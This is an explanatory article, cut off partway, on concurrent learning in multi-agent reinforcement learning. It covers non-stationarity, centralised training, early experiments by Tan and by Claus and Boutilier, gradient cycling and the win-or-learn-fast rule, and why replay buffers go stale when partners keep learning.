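# Concurrent learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how agents keep up with each other's changing policies

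## What changes when every agent learns at once

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several of these programs, called agents, in one environment. They might control robots on a warehouse floor, players in a video game, or cars at a junction. Usually the agents all learn during the same period, which researchers call concurrent learning. Unlike a lone learner, each agent must then cope with the fact that what works for it depends on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn.

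Most of the standard methods come from work on a single learner, so the difficulty is easiest to see from there.

### One agent in a fixed world

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nahavandi, 2018) explains the basics with an old test problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The *state* consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent's two *actions* are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. It earns a *reward* of 1 for every action that keeps the pole up and 0 otherwise. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the pole leans more than 10 degrees or the cart runs too far along its track. In many problems the agent gets only an *observation* of part of the state. A single photograph of the cart, for instance, would show the pole's angle but no velocities.

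A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its action from what it observes. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. To compare actions, the agent needs to know more than the next reward, since a push that keeps the pole up now may doom it two steps later. The usual yardstick is the *action value*, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

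$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Q-learning, the method behind much of what follows, estimates these values from experience. After each step the agent knows where it was ($s$), what it did ($a$), what it earned ($r$) and where it ended up ($s'$), and it corrects its estimate:

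$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the agent closes. The agent can store its estimates in a table when the problem is small, and uses a neural network instead when it is large.

Many later methods use two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how good they are. When the critic rates an action as better than expected, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again.

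*On-policy* methods improve the same policy that generated the data, so they need new data after each change of policy. *Off-policy* methods, such as Q-learning, can also learn from steps generated by a different policy, including an earlier version of the agent's own. They can therefore reuse past transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ by storing them in a *replay buffer* and sampling from it at random. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) gives the standard reason for using a buffer, which is that successive steps are correlated and random sampling weakens the correlation. Deep Q-learning pairs the buffer with a *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the value network that supplies the $Q(s',a')$ term, so that the learner's training target does not shift with every update.

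All of this assumes that the environment's rules don't change. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the reward function and the transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state, both stay fixed over time. The agent's policy may improve a great deal between Monday and Friday, but a push on the cart has the same effect on both days, so data recorded on Monday is still a fair sample of the cart's physics on Friday.

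### Several agents, and a world that moves

The multi-agent counterpart of this model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has $N$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, one transition function $p(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and a reward function for each agent. In the usual version, the agents act simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices. The next state and all the rewards depend on the *joint action*, the full list of choices.

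Now take the position of one agent, $i$, and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. Agent $i$ picks $a_i$. What happens next depends on $a_{-i}$, which it does not control, so the probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over everything the others might do:

$$p_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The same averaging gives the reward that agent $i$ can expect:

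$$r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The function $p$ on the right describes the environment itself and stays fixed. The other agents' policies are weights in the sum, so when they change, $p_i$ changes too. Suppose a heavy door opens only if two robots push together. If the partner pushes with probability 0.9, the first robot's push opens the door nine times in ten. If training lowers that probability to 0.2, the same push opens the door one time in five, even though the door has not changed.

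*Non-stationarity* here means that the rewards and transitions one agent experiences change because the other agents are changing their policies. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) note that a lone learner has a milder version of the problem, because its value estimates depend on its own later choices, which shift as it learns. With several learners, the environment itself also appears to shift.

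The description $p_i$ can be exact for a single episode. In *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, Malenfant (2026) proves that if the other agents keep their policies fixed during an episode and choose actions from the current state alone, then agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Whatever policy agent $i$ follows, the distribution of outcomes and the expected return are the same as in the full game. After the others update, agent $i$ faces a different single-agent problem in the next episode. The equivalence fails if the other agents remember earlier events or learn during an episode, unless the state includes their memory.

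The same analysis bounds how much agent $i$'s environment can change between two episodes. Let $D$ be the largest change, over all states, in the others' joint policy, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Agent $i$'s expected rewards shift by at most $2 R_{\max} D$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size, and the absolute changes in its transition probabilities, summed over next states, total at most $2D$. If the others act independently of one another, $D$ is at most the sum of their individual changes, so in the worst case many agents making small policy changes can alter the environment as much as one agent making a large change.

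How fast the other agent learns also matters. In a small two-player corridor game, Malenfant tracked a pattern of steps common to one agent's successful runs and counted the episodes until it stopped being common. The count was almost exactly inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate, so when the partner learned half as fast, the pattern lasted about twice as long.

### A game with two actions

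The smallest useful example has two agents, two actions and a single round. Both agents receive the same reward.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 6 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the partner plays A. For the agent, A is then worth $10q$ and B is worth $6(1-q)$.

| Partner's probability of A | Value of A | Value of B | Best action |
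|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.8 | B |

The payoffs are the same in both rows, but the best action is different. It switches at $q = 3/8$, where the two actions have equal value. If the partner drifts from 0.40 to 0.35, the agent's best action changes even though the values hardly move. A larger drift from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the values more but keeps the same best action. In the table, $D$ is 0.7, so Malenfant's bound allows a value to shift by up to 14. The actual shifts are 7 for A and 4.2 for B.

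If an agent keeps playing A, its average reward falls from 9 to 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states more generally that an agent's expected return can change even if the environment and its own policy stay the same.

An agent that does learn can still be slow to adapt. Suppose it has settled on estimates of 9 for A and 0.6 for B when the partner changes. It keeps choosing A, and its estimate for A falls towards 2. That is still higher than its estimate for B, which dates from when B was a bad choice. Barring a long run of bad luck with A, only exploration, the occasional random choice, will correct that estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a random choice one round in ten, the agent tries B about once in twenty rounds. Going by averages, it needs four tries before B's estimate overtakes A's, which takes about eighty rounds.

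Meanwhile, the partner is also learning. Because the agent has played A in nineteen rounds out of twenty, A is worth 9.5 to the partner and B only 0.3. So the partner may be moving back to A just as the agent gives A up.

In this game the agents can settle on a good outcome, since both want to match and neither has a reason to switch once both play A. Other games have no stable combination of fixed choices. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first responds to scissors, and so on. Albrecht and colleagues note that the usual single-agent conditions for value estimates to converge are generally not enough when several agents learn together.

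### A moving world and a hidden one

This problem can arise even when every agent knows the state, so better sensors won't necessarily solve it. The two-action game has only one state, which both agents know, and the value of A still falls from 9 to 2.

Partial observability is a different problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes an agent that cannot tell two distinct states apart and therefore behaves identically in both, even when the best actions differ. A robot in one of two identical corridors has this problem however long it has been learning, whether or not other agents are present. Remembering the turns it took may help. If its partners' policies are fixed, the environment it faces does not change over time, so old experience remains as useful as new experience.

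Partial observability and non-stationarity usually occur together in practice, and they overlap in one respect, since an agent rarely knows its partners' policies. Maisonhaute and colleagues observe that the less agents know about each other's policies, the more pronounced the non-stationarity becomes. One could treat the partners' policies as a hidden part of the state, but each may be a network with thousands of weights that changes with every update. Even if a partner shares what it currently observes, the agent still doesn't know how the partner will respond to it.

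### Training together, acting apart

The most direct solution is to replace the separate learners with a single central controller that receives every agent's observations and chooses the joint action. In the two-action game, it would have four options, worth 10, 0, 0 and 6, and these values never change.

Central learning removes the non-stationarity, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions per agent, three agents have $6^3 = 216$ joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by six. Albrecht and colleagues compared central learning with *independent learners*, which learn from their own data alone and treat each other as part of the environment. In their foraging task, two agents on an 11 by 11 grid collect two items, one of which needs both agents at once. The central learner had to explore 36 joint actions in each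 state, while each independent learner had only six actions to explore. Over 50 training runs the independent learners improved faster, and both approaches eventually found the optimal 13-step solution. This shows that removing non-stationarity can slow learning overall, though one small task in which the agents could see everything hardly shows that non-stationarity is harmless.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, classifies multi-agent methods by when they use central information. Some use it in both training and execution, as a central controller does, while others never use it. A large group in between uses *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which training draws on all agents' information but each resulting policy runs only on what its own agent observes or receives.

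In the two-action game, giving the critic both agents' actions keeps the value it has to estimate stable. A critic that receives only the agent's own action has to estimate the value of A, which is 9 one week and 2 the next. With both actions, it can estimate the value of both agents playing A, which is 10 every week. The actor does not need a critic after training, so the trained agent can act alone. However, a critic that receives both actions does not predict the partner's next action, and in games with more than one round, the value of a joint action also depends on what all the agents do afterwards.

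### Three meanings of "concurrent"

The word "concurrent" appears all over this literature, and it does not always mean the same thing.

In its broadest use, "concurrent learning" means that all agents update their policies during the same period. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) use the term this way in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, where they trace the "moving target problem" to agents that learn and adapt concurrently. They also report that Panait and Luke (2005) distinguished team learning, in which one learner handles a multi-agent problem, from concurrent learning, in which there are several learners.

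Gupta and colleagues use "concurrent learning" more specifically, for a training set-up in which each agent has its own policy and all the policies train at the same time. They contrast it with a central policy and with *parameter sharing*, in which all agents run copies of one network trained on everyone's experience. *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term in the same way, for agents that each learn their own network weights.

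Separate policies make it easier for agents to take on different roles, but they multiply the memory and computation needed, and each agent has to gather its own experience. Gupta and colleagues tried all three set-ups on a pursuit task in which eight pursuers hunted 30 evaders on a 16 by 16 grid. With a plain feed-forward network, separate policies and shared parameters both did better than the central policy.

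Sharing parameters does not remove the moving target, though, because one update to the common network changes every teammate's behaviour at once. Agents with shared parameters are therefore still learning concurrently in the broad sense, even though Gupta and colleagues would not call their training concurrent. In either set-up, old data can mislead a learner once its partners have changed, which is why *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) switched off the replay buffer.

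*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) uses "concurrent" most narrowly, for one type of centralised training with decentralised execution, meant for cases where storing all experience together is forbidden. Each agent has its own policy and critic and keeps its own copy of everyone's experience, so it must be able to observe what the others see and do. The survey puts two methods in this category: one in which agents share their intentions, and MD-MADDPG, in which agents take turns using a shared memory. This category can be called the "concurrent training scheme", which leaves "concurrent learning" for the general case.

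Agents can often pool their data during training. Nguyen and colleagues point out that training may take place in a simulator or a laboratory, where communication is unconstrained and extra state information is available. It is then easy to set up a single *shared replay buffer* of joint transitions, each of which records every agent's observation, action, reward and next observation at one time step.

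Outside the simulator, pooling can run into two kinds of obstacle, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call natural and artificial decentralisation. Natural limits come from physical reality, such as the range of a radio, while designers impose artificial ones, such as a cap on bandwidth, to keep a problem manageable. Both can get in the way because a central learner needs each agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step. Maisonhaute and colleagues cite a 2013 method by Kar and colleagues for agents that have too little energy to keep sending their local costs to a remote central unit, and that exchange information with their neighbours instead. Centralised training also needs a training phase separate from use, which agents that keep learning while they work do not have.

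## First experiments and proofs, 1993 to 2012

Agents that cannot share all their experience can still share part of it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) set out to measure how much this sharing helps. According to Tan, nobody had yet compared independent learners with an equal number of learners that communicate.

### Hunters that share what they see

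Tan's agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. At each step, a hunter or a prey could move up, down, left or right. According to Gal and McAllister's *Emergent Communication for Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2014), the grid measured 10 by 10, a catch gave a reward of 1.0, and every other step gave -0.1. A hunter saw only a small square around itself, and its state was the relative position of the nearest prey. A hunter that could see two cells in each direction had 26 possible states, 25 for the prey's position and one for "no prey in sight". Each hunter ran tabular Q-learning, and Tan counted the steps needed per capture, both during training and afterwards, when the hunters always took the action with the highest estimated value.

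In the first experiment, one hunter worked with a scout that moved at random and could not catch prey. The scout reported its moves and what it saw, and the hunter used the report whenever it saw no prey itself. The hunter caught prey in fewer steps with a scout than without, and the gain grew with the scout's range of vision. With the scout that had the shortest range, the difference during training was not statistically significant.

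Tan then let two hunters scout for each other, and compared them with two independent hunters at three ranges of vision.

| Hunters' range of vision | Mutual scouts in training | Mutual scouts in test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Worse | No difference |
| Middle | No difference | Better |
| Longest | Better | Better |

At the shortest visual range, a hunter could not keep a prey in sight long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. Its messages were accurate, but they gave the partner more states to learn about and too little information to act on.

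In the second experiment, the hunters shared what they had learned. Two hunters either used a single policy that both updated, or kept separate policies and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps, or shared episodes. In the last case, a hunter that caught a prey sent the successful episode to its partner, which replayed it to update its own estimates. All of these methods sped up learning, but none improved the final result, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that one was better than another. Early in training, episodes from an expert hunter that always took the shortest path to the prey helped more than any of these methods. Sharing episodes also has an advantage over sharing policies, because it works between hunters with different ranges of vision.

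Either hunter could catch the prey alone in this task, so the value of a move depended little on the partner's policy, and one hunter's experience was good evidence for the other. These conditions favour sharing. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov studied agents that competed for ten short-lived opportunities on a 20 by 20 grid. Agents that shared one policy in the same world did much worse than independent agents, but sharing helped a great deal when each agent shared its policy with a counterpart in a parallel world. Berenji and Vengerov attribute the poor result to a loss of diversity, because agents with the same policy tend to pursue the same opportunities.

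In Tan's third experiment, a capture now required both hunters to be on the prey's cell or next to it. Independent hunters learned to head straight for the nearest prey, which failed whenever they picked different ones, and their performance fluctuated without settling at a good level. A second group could also sense their partner's position, and a third group could do this and share their sightings of the prey. These two groups did better in the end but started more slowly because they had far more states to learn about. For hunters that see two cells in each direction, Gal and McAllister count 26 states for an independent hunter, 9,386 for one that tracks its partner's position, and 130,682 when the two also share sightings.

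The gain remained when there was only one prey, so the hunters could not choose different targets. Tan suspected that they had learned to herd the prey, but found their patterns of approach hard to analyse. The evidence here is weaker than in the other experiments because the learning curves come from typical runs.

All this communication mainly helps with partial observability, since a hunter does not learn from it how its partner's policy will change. Tan suggested that hunters might also share their intended actions to avoid collisions, and later researchers took up the idea.

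### Learners that track joint actions

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, removed partial observability altogether. Their agents repeatedly play a game with a single state and receive the same reward, so any remaining difficulty comes from the agents' learning. They compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner estimates a value $Q(a)$ for each of its own actions. A *joint-action learner* sees what its partner does and estimates a value $Q(a,b)$ for each pair of actions. It also counts the partner's past actions, takes their frequencies as the probabilities $\Pr(b)$ of what the partner will do next, and rates its own actions by the average

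$$EV(a) = \sum_b \Pr(b)\, Q(a,b)$$

The first test was a game with two actions, in which the agents earned 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, both kinds of learner coordinated quickly. The independent learners settled on each of the two matching pairs about half the time. The joint-action learners were only slightly faster, despite having much more information. Their estimates of $Q(a,b)$, like those of a critic that receives both actions, do not go out of date when the partner's policy changes. But to choose an action, they average these estimates over their beliefs about what the partner will do, which gives values close to those an independent learner estimates directly.

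In harder games, both kinds of learner can settle on a poor outcome. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The penalty game has three equilibria in fixed actions, two with a reward of 10 and one with a reward of 2. If one agent plays its action from one of the better equilibria while the other agent plays its action from the other, they receive a penalty $k$, which is zero or less.

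| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| $a_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Early in training the partner acts almost at random. Against a fully random partner, with $k = -100$, the first action earns $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$ on average and the middle one earns $2/3$. The middle action earns more on average whenever $k$ is below $-8$. Both agents therefore move towards the middle action, and once both choose it, it is each agent's best response to the other. Claus and Boutilier found that the chance of reaching a good equilibrium fell as the penalty grew, and that the general pattern was the same for both kinds of learner.

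Their climbing game shows how learners can improve step by step and still miss the best outcome.

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, $a_2$ and $b_2$ have the highest average rewards, about 3.7 and 1.7, while every other action averages below −5. The agents therefore start at $(a_2, b_2)$, which yields 5. The second agent eventually discovers that $b_1$ yields 6 against $a_2$. The first then finds that $a_1$ yields 7 against $b_1$, and they stay there. The best pair, $(a_0, b_0)$, yields 11, but an agent that switches to its action in that pair alone gets −30.

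Claus and Boutilier proved that in such games the probability of equilibrium play approaches 1 for both kinds of learner, under four conditions:

- The learning rate $\alpha_t$ falls over time, slowly enough that $\sum \alpha_t$ is infinite but fast enough that $\sum \alpha_t^2$ is finite.
- Every agent tries every action infinitely often.
- No action's probability is ever exactly zero.
- Exploration fades, so that in the limit each agent takes the action it estimates to be best.

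The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, so in the penalty game it allows them to settle on the equilibrium with a reward of 2 rather than one with a reward of 10. It covers only single-state games in which all agents receive the same reward. Convergence results for decentralised learners in more general settings came much later.

Reducing exploration over time matters because one agent's random choices distort the other's estimates. If each agent makes a random choice one round in ten, at least one agent does so in 19% of rounds with two agents and 65% with ten. But as exploration fades, any shift to a better pair of actions also takes longer, and Claus and Boutilier warn that their guarantee may be of little practical use in complicated games. Joint-action learners are also slow to adapt because it takes many rounds of the partner playing $b_1$ to outweigh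 a long record of $b_2$. In early experiments, basing beliefs on only the recent past helped.

Joint-action learners can use their extra information if they explore differently. After they settle for 2 in the penalty game, both agents' tables show that 10 is available. Claus and Boutilier tried rating each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. With $k = -10$ this did badly, because there are two ways to earn 10 and the agents could not settle on the same one. When the agents also weighted that reward by how likely the partner was to cooperate, they reached a good equilibrium every time. They also did so when they added the optimistic rating to the ordinary one, and they lost less reward while learning. An independent learner has no joint values, so it cannot rate actions optimistically in this way, and Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for it.

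### Why simultaneous gradient learners go round in circles

Agents with a common reward at least want the same thing. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities of showing heads. The first player's expected payoff is

$$V_1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

and the second player's is $V_2 = -V_1$. The only equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$, where both expect 0.

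Suppose each player keeps nudging its probability in whichever direction raises its own payoff, treating the other's probability as fixed. This is *gradient ascent*, the basic idea behind most training of neural networks. The rates of change are

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = 4\left(q - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial q} = -4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

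Write $x = p - 1/2$ and $y = q - 1/2$ for the distances from equilibrium. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^2 + y^2\right) = 2x(4y) + 2y(-4x) = 0$$

Each player is always improving its policy against the other's current one, but the distance from equilibrium never changes. The players therefore circle it forever, like the rock-paper-scissors players who keep countering each other's latest habit.

Real learners take steps of some finite size $h$, which makes matters worse. After one simultaneous step, $x$ becomes $x + 4hy$ and $y$ becomes $y - 4hx$. Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

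$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = \left(1 + 16h^2\right)\left(x^2 + y^2\right)$$

The circle becomes an outward spiral. With $h = 0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% per step. Players that start 0.1 from equilibrium are 0.5 away after about 82 steps, or just over two and a half turns, and then reach the limits at 0 and 1. With a step size ten times smaller, the same drift takes about 8,000 steps and 26 turns.

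In 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour worked out how gradient learners behave in every game with two players and two actions each, in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*. Let $r_{ij}$ be the first player's payoff when the players choose actions $i$ and $j$, and let $u = r_{11} - r_{12} - r_{21} + r_{22}$. Define $u'$ in the same way from the second player's payoffs. Cycling is possible only when $uu'$ is negative, as in matching pennies, where $u = 4$ and $u' = -4$. When both players receive the same reward, $u = u'$, so $uu'$ cannot be negative and the learners always settle. In the earlier game with payoffs of 10, 0, 0 and 6, $u$ and $u'$ are both 16, and the players end up both choosing A or both choosing B, depending on where they start.

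Singh and colleagues proved that the players' average payoffs always converge to the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, even if their policies keep cycling. In matching pennies, gains and losses cancel over each cycle, so each player's average payoff is 0, the same as at equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player knows the payoffs and sees the other's exact probabilities from the previous step. It also assumes infinitely small steps, but they extended the result to finite steps that shrink over time.

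An average payoff can conceal large swings, though. On a circle of radius 0.5, a player's expected payoff varies between −0.5 and 0.5. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, notes that a player can do arbitrarily badly at any given moment, as long as it does correspondingly well at another. The problem gets worse in games with several states, where an agent values an action partly by the state it leads to. If that state's value keeps cycling, the reward for a good decision may arrive after the value has dropped.

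### Win or learn fast

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proposed a remedy that changes how quickly each player learns but not the direction of its updates. Under this rule, called "win or learn fast" (WoLF), a player learns fast while it is losing and slowly while it is winning, because a winning player's opponent is likely to change its policy soon. A player is winning if its current policy gets more reward against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

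Matching pennies makes the effect easy to calculate. The equilibrium policy earns 0 against any opponent, so the first player is winning whenever $V_1 = 4xy$ is positive, and the second is winning whenever it is negative. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the slow learning rate and $\ell_{\max}$ the fast one. When $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the first player is winning, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4\ell_{\min}\, y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4\ell_{\max}\, x$$

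In this quarter of the turn, the quantity $\ell_{\max} x^2 + \ell_{\min} y^2$ stays constant, so the path is part of an ellipse. If it begins at $x = 0$, $y = d$, it ends at $y = 0$ and $x = d\sqrt{\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}}$, which is closer to the centre. The roles then reverse, and the distance shrinks by the same factor in the next quarter. Over a full turn it shrinks by a factor of $(\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max})^2$. If the fast rate is twice the slow one, each turn leaves a quarter of the previous distance, so three turns reduce the players' distance from the centre from 0.4 to about 0.006.

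Bowling proves that if both players follow this rule in a two-player, two-action game, their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The rule is needed only in the cycling case. In all other cases, the proof for ordinary gradient ascent still works, because changing the learning rate does not change whether a probability rises or falls. The proof still makes strict assumptions, namely that steps are infinitely small, that each player can compute its expected payoffs, and that each knows an equilibrium policy to compare its own with.

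A player that simply plays a known equilibrium policy fails to exploit a weak opponent. Bowling sets two standards for a learner. It should be *rational*, meaning that it learns a best response if the others settle on fixed policies, and its own policy should converge. Q-learning is rational but cannot settle on $p = 1/2$, because it learns to prefer a single action. Minimax-Q, an earlier method for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, converges because it always learns the policy with the best guaranteed result. It is not rational, since it keeps playing rock, paper and scissors equally often even against an opponent that nearly always plays rock. The win-or-learn-fast rule meets both standards in the small games covered by the theorem.

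For larger games, Bowling replaced the equilibrium policy with the average of the learner's own past policies. This makes sense in matching pennies, where the policies circle the equilibrium and so average out to it. Bowling tested this version on rock-paper-scissors, grid navigation, a simplified soccer game and a three-player form of matching pennies, but the theorem does not cover it, so its support is only experimental. In *Convergent gradient ascent in general-sum games*, Banerjee and Peng (2002) criticised the convergence properties of the original rule and proposed a more accurate version, guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium against a copy of itself or an ordinary gradient learner. All of these learners react to changes that have already happened, whereas in some later methods agents anticipate each other's updates.

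### Learning from the actions agents really take

The gradient proofs concern games with one state. In games with several states, a learner also needs a value for the state it has just reached, and in a competitive game this value can be defined in more than one way. Minimax-Q uses the value the learner could guarantee from that state against the strongest opponent. Minimax-Q is off-policy because this value does not depend on what either player goes on to do.

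Banerjee, Sen and Peng (2004), in *On-Policy Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the alternative. Suppose the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, reach $s'$, and choose $a'$ and $b'$ there. The on-policy update is

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a',b') - Q(s,a,b) \,\right]$$

The estimate now reflects how both players currently behave, including their mistakes. Computing it also doesn't require solving a small game at every step to find the guaranteed value. However, the estimate includes losses from exploration, so it can approach the minimax value only if the players' behaviour approaches minimax play. Banerjee and colleagues proved that such hybrids converge to the intended values under certain restrictions. In their experiments, agents trained against copies of themselves had better policies than the off-policy versions during some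 phases of exploration.

### Why an independent learner's world is not Markovian

Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes a *Markov* process, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of what happens next. In *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian*, Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011) set out formal conditions under which other learners break this assumption. Their main argument is that a partner's policy depends on the partner's experience, which in turn depends on the agent's earlier actions.

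In the game with payoffs of 10, 0, 0 and 6, an agent's reward for the same action in the same state can depend on earlier play. Suppose the partner values both of its actions at 5, has a learning rate of 0.1, and always takes the action it rates higher. It breaks the initial tie by playing A. If the agent also plays A, the partner earns 10 and raises its estimate for A to 5.5, so it will play A again. If the agent plays B, the partner earns nothing and lowers the estimate to 4.5, so it will switch to B. The game has only one state, so the agent faces the same state in the next round either way, but playing A then earns it 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

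Adding the time to the state would not make this process Markovian, because the time is the same in both histories and the difference comes from the agent's own previous action. It would work if the partner's policy followed a fixed schedule. The missing information is the partner's value estimates, which an independent learner cannot see. Malenfant's single-agent equivalence avoids this problem because the partner's policy stays fixed within each episode.

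Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners face this kind of history-dependent partner and still reach an equilibrium, because fading exploration and a falling learning rate let both policies settle. Until they do, an agent that records only its own actions and rewards may get different rewards for the same action and be unable to explain the difference from its record.

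## Stored experience that goes out of date, 2016 to 2017

Tan's hunters kept only a running estimate of each value, and each update slightly reduced the influence of a partner's old behaviour on it. Deep Q-learning also stores the raw experience and trains on it repeatedly. This works well for one agent, but when several agents learn at once, much of the stored experience comes from partners whose behaviour has since changed.

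### Why deep Q-learning needs its past

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same network design on seven Atari games, using only the screen images and the score. It outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Training lasted ten million frames, and the replay buffer held the latest million. For each update the agent drew 32 stored transitions at random and adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

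$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the buffer and $\theta^-$ are the target network's weights.

Mnih and colleagues had three reasons for using a buffer. Random sampling from it weakens the correlation between successive steps, each stored step can be used in many updates, and the buffer damps a feedback loop between the agent's behaviour and its training data. If the agent currently prefers to move left, most of its new data comes from the left of the screen. If its estimates then change to favour moving right, most of the new data comes from the right, and the network can oscillate or diverge. Sampling from a large buffer averages the data over many past versions of the agent's behaviour.

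A small buffer does less of this averaging. In *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty* (2026), which trains a single agent to steer a drill, the smallest buffer gave fast early progress but more erratic training. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) calls keeping the last million samples a common choice.

Q-learning accounts for changes in the agent's own policy but not for changes in its partners' policies, which also affected the stored rewards and next states. Averaging over stored experience stabilizes training for a single learner, but with several learners it mixes data from different environments.

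### Half a buffer of old data

In the coordination game, both agents earn 10 if both play A, 6 if both play B, and nothing otherwise. Suppose again that the partner's probability of playing A drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and that half the agent's stored rounds come from before the drop.

| Rounds used | Average for A | Average for B | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 9 | 0.6 | A |
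| After the switch | 2 | 4.8 | B |
| Half of each | 5.5 | 2.7 | A |

The mixed averages would be correct for a partner that plays A 55% of the time, but the agent has never had such a partner. It picks A, which now earns 2, although B would earn 4.8.

If a fraction $f$ of the buffer is old, the averages are $2 + 7f$ for A and $4.8 - 4.2f$ for B. They are equal at $f = 1/4$, so the agent keeps choosing A until three-quarters of the buffer is new. With a buffer of 100,000 rounds that discards the oldest first, this takes 75,000 rounds, assuming the agent tries each action as often as before. Without a buffer, the same agent needed about eighty rounds. If the partner kept learning, the buffer would hold rounds from many different policies, and the agent might never catch up.

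### Switching replay off

The simplest remedy is not to use the buffer. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* did this for agents that had to learn both how to act and what to tell each other. In its first method, *reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL), each agent uses Q-learning to choose an action and a message. A recurrent network carries memory from one step to the next to make up for what the agent cannot see. Each agent learns by trial and error whether a message was worth sending.

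This is hard because the sender and the receiver both start untrained. Suppose the sender sees a random bit, and the receiver must combine it with a bit of its own to choose an action that earns 1 rather than -1. Until the receiver learns to use the messages, every message earns 1 half the time and -1 the other half. The average reward is zero whatever the sender does, so the sender can't learn from it which message to send.

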